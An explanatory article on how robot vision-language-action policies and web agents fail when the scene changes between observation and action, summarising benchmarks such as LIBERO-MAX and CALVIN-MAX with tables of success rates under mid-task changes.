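# How robots and web agents cope when the world changes after they have looked

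## What is a stale observation, and why do agents act on one?

Robots and computer-use agents (programs that operate web pages, desktops or phones on a person's behalf) repeatedly observe their surroundings, choose an action based on that observation and carry it out. An observation is whatever the agent receives at one moment, such as a camera image, a screenshot or a text description of a page. The world can change before the agent acts, and an observation is stale once it no longer matches the world in a way that matters to the chosen action.

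A robot arm reaches for a cup that its camera shows near the edge of a table. After the arm starts moving, a person slides the cup aside. If the robot carries on with the movements it has already chosen, the gripper closes on nothing. Researchers stage such events deliberately. In *LIBERO-MAX*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) move a target object in simulation the moment the robot's hand first comes near it. *Asynchronous Fast-Slow Vision-Language-Action Policies for Whole-Body Robotic Manipulation* (2025) reports trials on a real robot in which a cup had fallen over, was upside down or had been taken away. The robot was supposed to return to its resting position and wait there until the cup was properly back in place.

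A web agent can fail in the same way. In *One Step, Four Clocks*, Chen and Wang (2026) had agents click the Continue button on a form. Two seconds after the page appeared, while the agent's model was still computing, a notice banner opened above the button and pushed it down. With Qwen3.8-27B, a vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text), the click aimed at the old position missed in all 100 trials. Chen and Wang ran the timing tests only on agents that had passed a check on a page that stood still, so misreading the page does not explain the misses.

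### The loop and its notation

*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the cycle for browser agents, and the same notation fits robots. At each step, the environment has a state s. The agent receives an observation o = O(s), where O stands for everything between the world and the agent, such as the camera or the screenshot tool. The agent then chooses an action a based on o and the goal g. The action changes the state, and the cycle starts again.

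This version of the loop does not include time. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) adds T_obs, the time when the agent captures the screenshot, and T_act, the time when it sends the click. The difference, T_act − T_obs, is the observation-to-action gap. If an agent passes each screenshot to a language model, the gap is at least as long as the model takes to answer. The agent chooses its action from O(s₁), where s₁ is the state at T_obs, and the action takes effect in s₂, the state at T_act.

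O also loses information, a condition known as partial observability. A camera image does not show the inside of a closed drawer, and a screenshot omits the rest of the page below it. The agent has to combine earlier observations with what it knows has happened since. In *Ego2World* (2026), which turns cooking videos into planning tasks, a record that an object was removed overrides the older frame that still shows it, and the object's new location counts as unknown until the agent has observed it. Partial observability makes staleness harder to detect, because a change out of view does not appear in the next observation either.

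### When an action counts as stale

Su, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, define the failure with a validity indicator v(a, s), which equals 1 if action a is valid in state s and 0 if it is not. An action is stale when v(a, s₁) = 1 and v(a, s₂) = 0: it was valid for the state the agent observed and is invalid for the state in which it lands. (Su and colleagues study screens, so they evaluate the first term on the screenshot itself.)

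Both conditions are needed. A click that would have missed its button even on the original screenshot has v(a, s₁) = 0, so it is an ordinary mistake. A clock ticking in the corner of the screen changes s but not v, so it makes nothing stale. An evaluator can work out v after an experiment, but an agent about to click cannot, so Su and colleagues have to estimate it from the stream of screen images.

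Jiang and colleagues use a slightly different test. They write Bind(a, s) for the concrete element or value that action a refers to in state s, and they count a fault when both the state and the binding have changed. For example, "Click at this point" refers to the Continue button in s₁ and to the banner in s₂. The binding test explains well how a correct click reaches the wrong target, but the validity test seems to cover more. In another of Chen and Wang's tasks, the agent must buy, sell or wait according to a trading signal, and the signal reverses while the agent is deciding. Pressing the buy button is now wrong, even though the action still refers to the same button.

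Chen and Wang divide the gap more finely by recording when the environment changes, when an observation becomes available, when the decision becomes final and when the application receives the action. They call an action "stale" only if the agent relied on an old observation although newer evidence was available before the decision became final. An action is "invalidated" if the environment changes after the decision becomes final, and "late" if the opportunity has closed by the time the action arrives. Any of these three kinds of action can meet Su and colleagues' definition, since it may have been right for the screen the agent saw. Chen and Wang's fourth group, "missed", covers cases where the relevant evidence disappears before the agent observes it.

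An observation is stale when it no longer matches the world, whatever its age. *Old Is Not False* (2026), on memory for video world models (models that generate a scene as an agent acts in it), calls a stored observation current if the recorded value equals the present one and outdated otherwise. Suppose an agent sees a closed door, opens it, looks again and closes it. The older observation is now current and the newer one is outdated. The paper assumes that only the agent changes the scene, so the agent's action log can show when something has returned to an earlier state. That assumption fails if a person moves a cup. Some papers do use "stale" to mean old. In *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026), an observation is stale if it falls outside a window of recent turns, whether or not its content still holds.

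### Robot policies and screen agents

How long an agent relies on a single observation depends on its design. Much recent work on robots uses vision-language-action models, or VLAs. According to *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, developers build a VLA by taking a model already trained on images and text from the web and training it further until it outputs robot movements. The input consists of camera images, a written instruction and, for robot arms, joint readings. Most VLAs use only the current input. Such a VLA cannot detect that a cup has moved, because it has no earlier image to compare with the new one. But it also stores no earlier position for the cup, so a new image may be all it needs.

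However, the model gets a fresh image only at intervals. Most VLAs for robot arms predict an action chunk, a sequence of H movements, from one observation. As *VLASH* (2025) describes, the robot then carries out the first K movements (K ≤ H) before the model predicts the next chunk. Chunking reduces the build-up of small errors and spreads the computation of a large model over many movements, according to *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). But all the movements in a chunk rely on the same image, which is most out of date when the robot makes the last one.

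World-action models, or WAMs, predict how the scene will develop together with the robot's movements. Most of them start from a model that generates video. *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (2026) distinguishes them from VLAs, which go from observation and instruction to movements without explicitly modelling future states. A forecast could plausibly help with a ball that is already rolling, but it helps much less when a hand enters the scene a second later, because the forecast starts from the old observation. Kadam and Parsa mention one WAM, DreamZero, that replaces its predicted frames with real observations after every chunk so that errors do not accumulate.

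Agents that work on screens differ mainly in what they read. A screenshot agent receives the pixels of the page and usually answers with coordinates to click. A DOM agent reads the document object model, the browser's structured description of the page, and acts on named elements through it. Hybrid agents take both. A DOM agent has an advantage in the banner case, because a reference to the Continue button normally stays with the button when it moves. Its observations can still go stale, because, as Jiang and colleagues point out, an element's identifier or visibility can change too, and a price can change inside an element that hasn't moved.

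### How fast information ages

The shortest time scale is a fraction of a second, in the robot's queue of movements. Kadam and Parsa report that large VLAs run a few computations per second, whereas robots need tens of commands per second, so each computation produces a chunk of several movements. In *AdaPolicy* (2026), the model for one real arm predicts 32 movements and queues the first 16. The arm carries out 30 per second, so a full queue lasts a little over half a second. When eight movements are left, the model starts computing the next chunk from a new image. The arm spends about a quarter of a second on those eight, which were computed from an older image and cannot respond to anything that first appears in the new one.

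Pausing the arm while the model computes does not remove the problem. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) describes two ways to run a model that needs 80 milliseconds to produce a chunk of actions on a desktop graphics card. In synchronous execution, the robot finishes the planned part of its chunk, then stands idle until the model has computed the next one. In asynchronous execution, it carries out the rest of the old chunk while the model computes. Standing idle keeps the robot from acting on the old chunk during the computation, but as *SmolVLA* (2025) notes, the robot still moves open-loop within each chunk, taking no account of new images until the chunk is used up.

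Su and colleagues describe the usual agent as taking a screenshot, reasoning, acting, sleeping for a fixed delay and repeating. Language models take seconds to reason about a screen, so several seconds commonly pass between the screenshot and the action. Jiang and colleagues attribute the resulting faults to the lack of a standard way for an outside program to freeze a browser page while it decides. Without one, the agent cannot check the page and act on it in a single indivisible step. Ordinary pages change enough in those seconds to cause errors. On the Forbes homepage, for example, an advertisement that loads late can cover the spot where an agent was about to click, and the click then opens the advertiser's page.

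Maps, memories and plans age over minutes to days. Together with instructions and hints, they form prior guidance, which is information given or stored before the current observation. Mobility VLA, one of the systems in Kadam and Parsa's survey, finds its destination in a video tour of the building, and a tour filmed last week shows the furniture as it was then. Software agents collect similar information whenever they query a tool. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) lists database records, the status of GitHub issues and documents in a Slack workspace. Each query returns a snapshot that someone else's edit can immediately make outdated, but the snapshot stays in the agent's context. A faster model would shorten the gaps in the queue and at the screen, but it would not bring an old tour up to date.

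### What can change, and when

Changes also differ in which part of the loop they affect. Some alter the scene itself, as when a cup moves, an obstacle appears, or a banner displaces a button. On a screen, the layout may stay fixed while a value changes, as in Chen and Wang's task, where a verification code expires before the agent has typed it. These changes can turn v from 1 to 0 while the action is pending.

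Other changes affect only how the scene looks. When the lights dim, every object is still where it was, so a reach already under way remains valid, and the earlier image may even be a better guide than the new one. The right response can therefore be the opposite of the one for a moved cup. *CALVIN-MAX* (2026), a benchmark that separates perceptual from physical changes, explicitly targets policies that keep their progress when the view is corrupted and drop it once an object has moved.

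The agent's own body or sensors can also change. If a camera is knocked, the same scene yields a different image, and if a motor fails, the same command has a different effect. Finally, the goal can change. Some robot systems accept corrections from a user while they work, and a correction can invalidate a pending action even though the last observation is still accurate. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark covers changes in scene, appearance and sensors with eight types of event, including moved targets, switched lighting and shifted cameras, but it keeps the instruction fixed.

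How long a change lasts also matters. A transient change, such as a flicker of light or a notification, passes by itself, so an agent can wait it out. A persistent change, such as a moved cup, stays until the task ends, so waiting does not help. All of Zhang and colleagues' events are persistent. Steady movement causes a different problem. In Chen and Wang's tests, running the model again on a new screenshot nearly always worked after a target had jumped once and stopped, but it failed every time when the target drifted at two pixels per second, because the target kept moving during the second computation too.

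A mid-task change, which arrives after the agent has begun to act, also differs from a condition present from the start. Much of the older work on robustness studies conditions present from the start. *ROBUSTNAV* (Chattopadhyay, Hoffman and colleagues, 2021), for example, tested simulated robots navigating indoor apartments under seven visual corruptions, such as blur, low light and dirt on the lens, and four movement corruptions, such as a drift to one side or a motor that could no longer turn the robot one way. With a colour camera and a position sensor, the robots reached a given point in 98.8% of clean episodes. Heavy spatter on the lens cut that to 33.6%, and the turning fault cut it to 20.6%. Adding an undamaged depth sensor raised success under spatter to 98.9% but did not change the result for the turning fault.

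Those percentages come from navigation networks of 2021 and are weak evidence about current models. The test also differs from a change during the task because the spatter or failed motor was present from the robot's first step until the episode ended, so there was no earlier, cleaner observation to go stale. Chattopadhyay and colleagues even let the robots practice in the corrupted setting for about 166,000 steps before the evaluation. With full supervision, this practice raised success under spatter to 91.8%. A robot whose camera shifts halfway through a reach gets no such practice. Its arm has already moved based on the earlier images, and more movements may be queued.

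## How much success do robot policies lose when the scene changes mid-task?

Comparing how often a robot policy (the trained model that chooses the robot's movements) succeeds with and without a mid-task change can give a misleading estimate of the change's effect. Two separate runs of the same task can differ before anything changes. The hand may approach the cup from the left in one and from above in the other, so the difference in success rates also includes chance differences in approach. Averages also hide what happened on individual tasks. A policy that loses 100 tasks to the change and gains 100 others appears unharmed, and a policy that fails most tasks anyway has few successes to lose.

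### Two runs with one history

LIBERO-MAX, Zhang and colleagues' simulated benchmark of September 2026, tests robot policies with pairs of runs. Each pair uses the same task, instruction, simulator starting state and random seed for the policy, and has one event assigned to it. In the Base run, the policy works through the task without the event while the evaluation program records every action. In the Dynamic run, the program restores the starting state, replays the recorded actions up to a trigger, applies the event and returns control to the policy, leaving any queued actions in place. The program checks that the two runs are identical up to the trigger, so a difference in outcome comes from the event.

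The trigger fires when the robot's hand first comes within 18 centimetres of the object it is reaching to grasp. At that point the robot usually isn't holding anything. Because the trigger depends on distance rather than elapsed time, the event happens at about the same stage of the task for slow and fast policies.

There are eight types of event, all of which make persistent changes. One moves the target object, and another moves the receptacle it belongs in. Two alter the robot's view, one by shifting the camera's position, angle and field of view, and the other by adding noise to the image and blacking out part of it. Three change how the scene looks, by switching the lighting, switching the colours or dropping five irrelevant objects onto the work surface. The last puts an obstacle in the region the hand approaches through.

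Each type has 1,000 pairs, so each policy is tested on 8,000 pairs, or 16,000 runs. Zhang and colleagues tested fourteen policies on the full set: eight VLAs, five WAMs, and one hybrid, a VLA also trained to predict future states.

Of the pairs, 5,600 come from LIBERO-Plus and 2,400 from LIBERO-PRO, two earlier benchmarks that alter a scene before the robot starts. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) varies seven things, including the camera viewpoint, the lighting, the layout of the objects and the wording of the instruction. The ten models tested on it lost most when the viewpoint or the robot's starting pose was unusual, and modest alterations could cut success from 95% to below 30%, according to a later version of *LIBERO-Plus*. The Base runs keep these alterations and leave out only the added event, so Base scores are lower than those developers usually publish. SmolVLA, a small VLA, succeeded in 85.0%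 of 200 ordinary LIBERO episodes but in only 26.1% of its Base runs.

### Lost, kept and gained successes

Let Y⁰ᵢ equal 1 if the Base run of case i succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let Y¹ᵢ do the same for the Dynamic run. Over N pairs, the average paired change is

Δ = (1/N) Σᵢ (Y¹ᵢ − Y⁰ᵢ)

and multiplying by 100 gives percentage points. Each pair has one of four outcomes. The policy can succeed in both runs (a kept success), succeed only in Base (a lost success), succeed only in Dynamic (a gained success) or fail in both. Kept successes and double failures add zero to the sum, so Δ is simply the number gained minus the number lost, divided by N.

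MolmoAct2, a VLA, succeeded in both runs of 5,091 pairs, only the Base run of 1,336, only the Dynamic run of 264, and neither run of the remaining 1,309. Its Base success is (5,091 + 1,336) / 8,000, or 80.3%, and its Dynamic success is (5,091 + 264) / 8,000, or 66.9%. The 13.4-point difference understates the losses because the gains offset some of them. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report conditional regression, the share of Base successes that the event turned into failures. For MolmoAct2 it is 1,336 out of 6,427, or 20.8%.

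SmolVLA solved only 2,086 cases in Base and lost 1,170 of them, or 56.1%, the largest share of any policy. It also gained 287 successes, more than MolmoAct2 did, and its success rate fell by 11.0 points, the smallest drop of all fourteen policies. A reader who saw only the point drop might therefore call it the most robust.

A policy can gain a success without dealing with the event well, since a target that moves a few centimetres may end up somewhere the policy handles better. Gains can also offset losses. In a separate run of the 1,000 camera cases, HiMem-WAM lost 66 successes and gained 67.

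The table lists the *LIBERO-MAX* results for every policy, ordered from the smallest share of successes lost to the largest. Where Zhang and colleagues do not report that share, it is calculated from their counts.

| Policy | Type | Base success | Dynamic success | Change in points | Base successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct2 | VLA | 80.3% | 66.9% | −13.4 | 20.8% |
| π0.5 | VLA | 79.7% | 65.7% | −13.9 | 21.6% |
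| DM0.5 | VLA | 79.8% | 62.1% | −17.7 | 25.5% |
| Cosmos-Policy | WAM | 77.4% | 59.3% | −18.2 | 25.8% |
| HiMem-WAM | WAM | 73.0% | 57.7% | −15.3 | 26.6% |
| VLA-JEPA | hybrid | 73.5% | 54.3% | −19.2 | 30.0% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | VLA | 70.3% | 52.0% | −18.3 | 30.3% |
| GR00T N1.7 | VLA | 69.3% | 50.0% | −19.3 | 33.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | VLA | 64.3% | 43.2% | −21.1 | 37.1% |
| Light-WAM | WAM | 54.8% | 37.3% | −17.5 | 37.9% |
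| DiT4DiT | WAM | 65.1% | 39.4% | −25.7 | 42.3% |
| X-VLA | VLA | 62.6% | 37.7% | −24.9 | 43.3% |
| Fast-WAM | WAM | 42.0% | 24.0% | −18.0 | 49.8% |
| SmolVLA | VLA | 26.1% | 15.0% | −11.0 | 56.1% |

Every policy's success rate drops by 11.0 to 25.7 points when the scene changes mid-task, and none of the drops appears to be due to chance. The statistical test compares the number of successes lost with the number gained, because a change with no real effect would produce about as many of each. MolmoAct2 lost five times as many successes as it gained.

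As the last column shows, the policies that solve the most Base cases, where nothing is disturbed, also tend to keep the largest share of them when the scene changes. The two with the lowest Base scores lose about half or more. A plausible reason is that a weak policy only just succeeds in many of the cases it solves, so a small disturbance is enough to make it fail. X-VLA and DiT4DiT are exceptions, since they solve about as many Base cases as OpenVLA-OFT but lose a larger share.

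Some runs never reach the trigger because the policy fails before its hand gets near the object. Zhang and colleagues count these cases anyway, so that a policy can't improve its score by failing early. This modestly lowers the average loss, since a change that never happens can't reduce success. The share of cases that reach the trigger ranges from 87.7% for SmolVLA to 96.6% for MolmoAct2. Averaged over only those cases, SmolVLA's loss would be about 12.6 points instead of 11.0.

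Low Base scores distort comparisons between groups of tasks too. All fourteen policies lose fewer points on the cases from LIBERO-PRO than on those from LIBERO-Plus, but they also solve fewer of them in Base runs. On the LIBERO-PRO cases that rearrange object positions, SmolVLA succeeds in only 0.4% of Base runs, so an event can lower its score by at most 0.4 points. The overall finding does not depend on such cases, since the policies still lose 10.7 to 23.4 points when each of the 17 source categories gets equal weight.

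### Which changes cost most

Moving the target was the most damaging event for eleven of the fourteen policies. The next table ranks the eight event types by median loss, calculated from Zhang and colleagues' figures for each policy and rounded to whole points.

| Event | Median loss in points | Smallest loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target moved | 41 | 23.9 (SmolVLA) | 52.5 (GR00T N1.7) |
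| Camera shifted | 29 | none; gain of 0.9 (HiMem-WAM) | 55.9 (X-VLA) |
| Sensor noise | 27 | 17.3 (GR00T N1.7) | 67.9 (DiT4DiT) |
| Receptacle moved | 25 | 13.8 (π0.5) | 52.4 (X-VLA) |
| Distractors added | 13 | 3.5 (X-VLA) | 26.3 (OpenVLA-OFT) |
| Obstacle inserted | 4 | 1.8 (MolmoAct2) | 8.3 (GR00T N1.7) |
| Colours switched | 3 | 0.0 (HiMem-WAM) | 24.4 (DiT4DiT) |
| Lighting switched | 1 | none; gain of 0.7 (X-VLA) | 7.6 (DiT4DiT) |

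The order fits the validity test. A reach already under way stays valid under new lighting, but a moved target requires a different movement, starting from a position the policy may seldom have encountered in training. A shifted camera falls between the two because the objects haven't moved, but the policy has to locate them from an unfamiliar angle.

The same events tend to be hard for different policies. Across pairs of policies, the rank correlation between their eight losses averages 0.80, where 1 would mean an identical order. But there are large exceptions. Fast-WAM's success rate fell from 43.4% in the Base runs for sensor noise to 0.3% once the noise appeared. DiT4DiT lost 67.9 points to the same event and 24.4 points when the colours switched, which hardly affected most of the others. X-VLA suffered most from the camera shift, while HiMem-WAM had no net loss from it and Light-WAM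 lost only 3.0 points.

Zhang and colleagues group the distractors with the lighting and colour switches in one family, "appearance and clutter", whose average loss ranges from 1.2 to 16.2 points. Within this family, most policies lose far more success when new objects appear on the table than when the lighting or colours change. OpenVLA-OFT, for example, lost 26.3 points to distractors, 3.5 to the colour switch and 1.2 to the lighting switch.

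The small drop in success caused by obstacles should be interpreted with some caution. In LIBERO-MAX, the obstacle appears at the same trigger as the other events, when the robot's hand is already close to the target, and it may often land beside the remaining path. *CALVIN-MAX* adopts the same eight events but inserts obstacles earlier so that they lie in the robot's way. LIBERO-MAX also records only whether the robot completes the task, so a robot that knocks the obstacle aside and still delivers the cup counts as a success.

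The ranking also depends on how strong each event is. Each type comes in two fixed variants, and a policy's success can differ between them by up to 35.6 points for π0.5 under a camera shift and up to 36.4 for HiMem-WAM when the receptacle moves. The variants use different source tasks, so the strength of the event does not explain the whole difference. Even so, a benchmark with gentler camera shifts or harsher lighting could rank the events differently. It is safest to conclude that, at the strengths tested, moved objects and a degraded view greatly reduced success for most of these policies, while changes in light and colour reduced it little for most of them.

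### Does predicting the scene help?

In *LIBERO-MAX*, WAMs do not consistently cope better with change than VLAs, even though WAMs forecast the scene. The two kinds of policy are mixed throughout the ranking by Dynamic score. VLAs have the three highest scores and the lowest, while WAMs have the fourth, fifth and second lowest. VLAs lose 11.0 to 24.9 points, and WAMs lose 15.3 to 25.7.

Results for individual events hint at a difference between WAMs and VLAs. Under sensor noise, the median loss is about 40 points for the five WAMs and about 21 for the eight VLAs. The two policies that the camera shift barely affects are both WAMs. But five WAMs are too few to support a conclusion about WAMs in general, and they differ from one another in more than their forecasts. Fast-WAM, for instance, learned from video and actions together but generates no future video when it runs.

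Other work is more favourable to prediction. In *Do World Action Models Generalize Better than VLAs?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that WAMs succeeded more often than VLAs under a range of perturbations. *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026) reports a more controlled comparison, in which researchers started with a model that predicted only actions and added the prediction of future states in several different ways. The additions improved overall performance and visual robustness on LIBERO-Plus. On RoboTwin 2.0, another simulated benchmark, they raised success in long tasks by 1.3% to 3.7% for models trained in clean scenes and tested in randomized ones. Predicting future states helped little in tasks that depended mainly on immediate visual feedback.

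These findings are compatible with the mixed ranking. LIBERO-Plus alters the scene before the robot moves, so the first forecast already starts from the altered scene. In LIBERO-MAX, the mid-task event makes earlier forecasts out of date. That may be why the advantage fades, but nobody has yet run the decisive test, which would compare one model with and without prediction on the same mid-task events. Comparing the fourteen released policies can't settle the question, because they also differ in size and training data.

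### The claim that VLAs ignore background and occlusion

Yakefu, Xie and colleagues (2025) take nearly the opposite view of robustness in *RoboChallenge*. They run an online service that lets researchers test models on ten real robots. The lighting in their laboratory varies from day to day, and the cameras slowly drift out of position. They chose not to correct for either, partly because they consider vision-language-action models (VLAs) "inherently more robust against perturbations and distractions" than smaller models, and partly because background changes had not altered their results much.

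Yakefu and colleagues illustrated the point with a small test. They took one input from a typical run, altered its images by hand, for example with a different background or an occlusion, and fed the original and altered versions to the models. The predicted movements stayed largely the same. They call this a proof of concept, and it is no more than that, because they compared predictions for a single moment and did not measure a success rate with the altered images. In a full run, a slightly different movement leads to a different next image, so small errors can build up over many steps.

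The two studies agree on lighting and colour. LIBERO-MAX also tested π0.5, the strongest model in the RoboChallenge tests of October 2025, in a version adapted to the benchmark. Its success rate rose by 0.2 points when the lighting changed and fell by 2.0 points when the colours changed. These results come from full runs in simulation, and they support the decision to tolerate changing light in the laboratory.

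These results do not support a general claim of robustness to disturbance. The same model, π0.5, lost 10.9 points when five irrelevant objects appeared, 22.3 under sensor noise and 23.9 after a camera shift. The sensor noise test is the closest match to the hand-made occlusions because it also blacks out 8% or 16% of the image, but we can't tell how much of the loss came from the blacked-out area and how much from the noise. The camera shift result is harder to compare with the laboratory's cameras, since their slow drift is presumably much smaller than the shifts in the benchmark.

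The small test also left out moved objects, for which a steady prediction is exactly the failure to avoid.

Real-robot evidence on object placement agrees with the simulation results. Yakefu and colleagues report that measured success could range from 0% to 100% with the same props, task and model. One reason was that certain object positions made success much more likely, and testers who wanted a good result learned to use them. The researchers therefore laid a reference image over the live camera picture so that every tester put the objects in nearly the same places. This means they control most tightly the factor that reduced success most in LIBERO-MAX, and control only loosely the factor that reduced it least. However, their observation concerns where objects are at the start of a run, so it is not direct evidence about objects that move during one.

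### Limits of the measurements

All LIBERO-MAX runs took place in simulation, where a cup can jump to a new position between steps. A person takes time to move a real cup, and the robot may see the hand coming. Automatic checks confirmed that each moved object was properly supported, within reach and visible, but they do not prove that every changed task was still possible. Human judges had not finished reviewing the cases when Zhang and colleagues published. Some of the recorded losses may therefore come from tasks that no policy could have finished.

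The fourteen policies ran with the settings their developers released. π0.5 carried out 5 movements between observations (its query interval), while X-VLA carried out 30. Changing the interval for four of the policies affected their scores, but they still lost success at every setting. The models also differ in training data and in size, from 0.45 billion parameters for SmolVLA to about 7 billion for OpenVLA-OFT. The table therefore ranks these releases without showing which design choice made one handle scene changes better than another.

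Comparing only the Base and Dynamic runs also cannot show whether a policy failed because the new scene is hard in itself or because the change came mid-movement. *CALVIN-MAX* adds a third run to separate these causes. Its ten policies lost only 4.4 to 9.9 points, but it scores each short instruction separately, so those figures do not show that its policies are more robust.

Finally, each run contains only one event, just before the grasp. The test therefore doesn't cover a cup knocked out of the gripper on its way to the shelf, or a second change that happens while the robot is still recovering from the first. Zhang and colleagues propose adding sequences of events later.

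## Does the moment of the change matter, and does looking more often help?

Suppose someone knocks the camera while a robot's arm is halfway to a cup. The new view may be hard for the policy to use, and it might have been just as hard at the start of the task. The arm may also still have queued movements that the policy chose from the old view. But the gripper is already near the cup, so less of the task remains. Zhang and colleagues' paired runs combine these effects in one number. *CALVIN-MAX*, a benchmark from November 2026, separates them by running each case a third time.

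### Three runs of the same case

*CALVIN-MAX* builds on CALVIN, a simulated table with blocks, a drawer, a slider and a switch. The robot gets a chain of five instructions in the same scene, with 360 steps for each, and the chain ends as soon as the robot fails one. Each case in *CALVIN-MAX* introduces one change during one instruction, called the affected instruction.

In the Base run, nothing changes. In the Pre run, the change is already in place when the affected instruction begins. In the Mid run, it happens while the robot is moving, usually when the gripper first comes within 6 centimetres of the object it needs. All three runs share the same actions until the affected instruction begins, and Mid keeps repeating Base's actions until the change happens. Pre and Mid get the same change, so if a block jumps to a certain spot in Mid, it is already there when the instruction begins in Pre.

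Let Ȳ_B, Ȳ_P and Ȳ_M be the success rates on the affected instruction in the three runs. Then

Ȳ_M − Ȳ_B = (Ȳ_P − Ȳ_B) + (Ȳ_M − Ȳ_P)

total effect = configuration effect + timing effect

The configuration effect is the change in success rate when the scene has already changed at the start of the instruction. The timing effect is the further change in success rate when the scene changes mid-motion instead. A negative timing effect means that commitment to the old scene hurts more than earlier progress helps, and a positive one means the reverse. The two effects always add up to the total effect because Ȳ_P cancels out. X-VLA succeeded in 81.8% of Base runs, 69.6% of Pre runs and 73.2% of Mid runs, so its configuration effect is −12.2 points and its timing effect is +3.6, for a total of −8.6.

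The comparison only works if a replayed run reproduces the original. Restoring a saved state in CALVIN can shift objects by up to a centimetre, so the evaluation program replays every run from the beginning. Of 293 check runs that replayed the actions without changing anything, 290 had the same outcome as the original on every instruction.

### Changes to the view and changes to the scene

The hypotheses came from a first set of 672 cases and were recorded on 4 November 2026, before testing began, in an internal record rather than a public registration. The study then tested ten released policies on 1,526 held-out cases each. Of these cases, 1,377 use the eight event types from LIBERO-MAX. In the other 149, something pushes the robot's arm or a block slips from its gripper.

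The table's success rates and total effects cover the 1,377 cases with the eight event types. A perceptual change alters what the robot sees by changing the camera position, sensor noise, lighting, colours or distractors. A physical change moves the target or receptacle, adds an obstacle or disturbs the robot. The two timing columns include only cases in which the change took place.

| Policy | Base | Pre | Mid | Total effect in points | Timing effect, perceptual | Timing effect, physical |
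|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOWER | 92.7% | 84.6% | 88.2% | −4.6 | +5.1 | +2.3 |
| Seer-Large | 85.1% | 77.3% | 79.6% | −5.5 | +4.4 | −1.9 |
| X-VLA | 81.8% | 69.6% | 73.2% | −8.6 | +6.8 | +1.0 |
| MoDE | 79.3% | 71.2% | 73.6% | −5.7 | +5.1 | −1.0 |
| π0.5 | 75.0% | 69.0% | 70.0% | −5.0 | +1.6 | +0.3 |
| UniVLA | 71.5% | 59.8% | 61.7% | −9.8 | +5.0 | −2.9 |
| GR-1 | 66.5% | 53.4% | 56.6% | −9.9 | +6.6 | +1.0 |
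| OpenVLA-OFT | 57.2% | 45.2% | 47.5% | −9.7 | +5.6 | +1.0 |
| RoboFlamingo | 51.4% | 44.7% | 47.0% | −4.4 | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| 3D Diffuser Actor | 38.2% | 30.6% | 32.1% | −6.1 | +7.8 | −5.0 |
| All ten, equal weight | 69.9% | 60.5% | 63.0% | −6.9 | +5.4 | −0.6 |

Every policy loses between 4.4 and 9.9 points to a mid-motion change, and would have lost more if the change had been present from the start of the instruction. Perceptual changes account for the difference. The average loss from them is 5.4 points smaller when they arrive mid-motion (95% interval 4.3 to 6.4), and sensor noise and distractors account for most of this reduction.

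For physical changes, the study found no detectable effect of timing. A moved block lowers success about as much whether the robot finds it in the new place or sees it move there. The timing effect averages −0.6 points, with an interval from −2.2 to +0.9, so the data are still consistent with timing lowering success by up to 2.2 points.

The average timing effect differs by 6.0 points between perceptual and physical changes, but the difference is significant for only four of the ten policies individually. Three versions of MoDE that differ only in training seed varied by about 4 points on the same measure. The finding therefore applies to the ten policies as a group, and the table isn't a reliable basis for ranking them.

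The comparison also uses a selected set of physical cases. The planned change took place in 74% of the perceptual cases but only 52% of the physical ones, mostly because the program could not find a valid place for a moved target or an obstacle. Cases without a change keep their Base outcome and still count in the success rates, so the total effects understate the effect of a change that actually happens.

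### Why earlier progress can outweigh an outdated plan

If the policy starts a reach from a clean image and noise then covers the view, the reach is still aimed at the right place and the gripper is already most of the way there. In the Pre run, the policy has to make the whole approach from noisy images. Starting from a clean image loses much of its advantage when someone moves the cup, because the gripper has been moving towards the cup's old position.

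*CALVIN-MAX* tests this explanation by rewinding the robot. At the moment of a perceptual change, the program moves the arm back to where it was when the instruction began and resets the policy's memory to the same point, but leaves the world changed. If the benefit comes from the motion already under way, rewinding should remove it. Rewinding did remove it for every policy, with ordinary Mid runs succeeding 3.0 to 20.4 points more often than rewound runs. The program did not rewind a robot that was touching an object, so the test excludes cases where the robot held a block.

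Only three policies passed a stricter test, which required the success rate of rewound runs to be within 3 points of the rate for Pre runs. Most of the remaining gap seems to come from the time limit, because a rewound robot starts again with only the steps that were left, typically 28 to 66 fewer than in Pre. When the researchers held Pre to the same number of steps, the gap for 3D Diffuser Actor shrank from 12.4 points to 1.3, and the gap for every other policy except UniVLA also came within 2 points of zero. This check was exploratory, but it makes it less likely that rewinding causes some other, unexplained harm.

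Another test discards the queued movements at the moment of the change, so that the policy must choose new ones from the altered view. This made X-VLA perform worse. X-VLA carries out 20 movements before it looks again, and the queue accounted for 4.7 of the 6.2 points by which its Mid runs beat its rewound runs. Because only the view was corrupted and the scene itself had not changed, the queued movements were still suitable, and they were better than the ones the policy would have chosen from the corrupted view.

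FLOWER, MoDE and UniVLA benefited more from the arm's position and the policy's memory than from the queue. Four policies look again after every movement and have no queue, yet their Mid runs scored 4.0 to 8.1 points higher than their rewound runs.

Two small exploratory tests fit this explanation. Three policies lost 6 to 15 points when sensor noise began at the start of an instruction, 4 to 10 when it began just before the grasp, and at most 3 when it began after contact. Under noise four times as strong as usual, FLOWER succeeded in 37% of Pre runs and 70% of Mid runs, compared with 88% without noise. Progress does not always help much, however. UniVLA, which has only one camera, succeeded in 68% of runs without noise but only 5% of Pre runs and 10% of Mid runs.

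The recorded movements suggest that when a block moves, many failures happen after the gripper has turned towards the new position, when the robot has to approach and grasp the block from a position it did not plan to start from. The gripper usually turned that way within a few steps, in both failed and successful runs. This doesn't prove that the policy detected the move, since the new position may simply lie ahead of the motion. Reaching for the old position does not appear to be the main cause of failure. The gripper came within 3 centimetres of the old spot in only 27 of 150 failed runs in which a block had moved (18%), a similar share to the 61 of 463 successful runs (13%).

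In an exploratory set of 230 cases, however, policies completed the new task 9.4 points less often when the instruction changed mid-motion than when they had it from the start. Even then, only 4 of the 38 failed runs completed the old task instead.

### The next instruction suffers too

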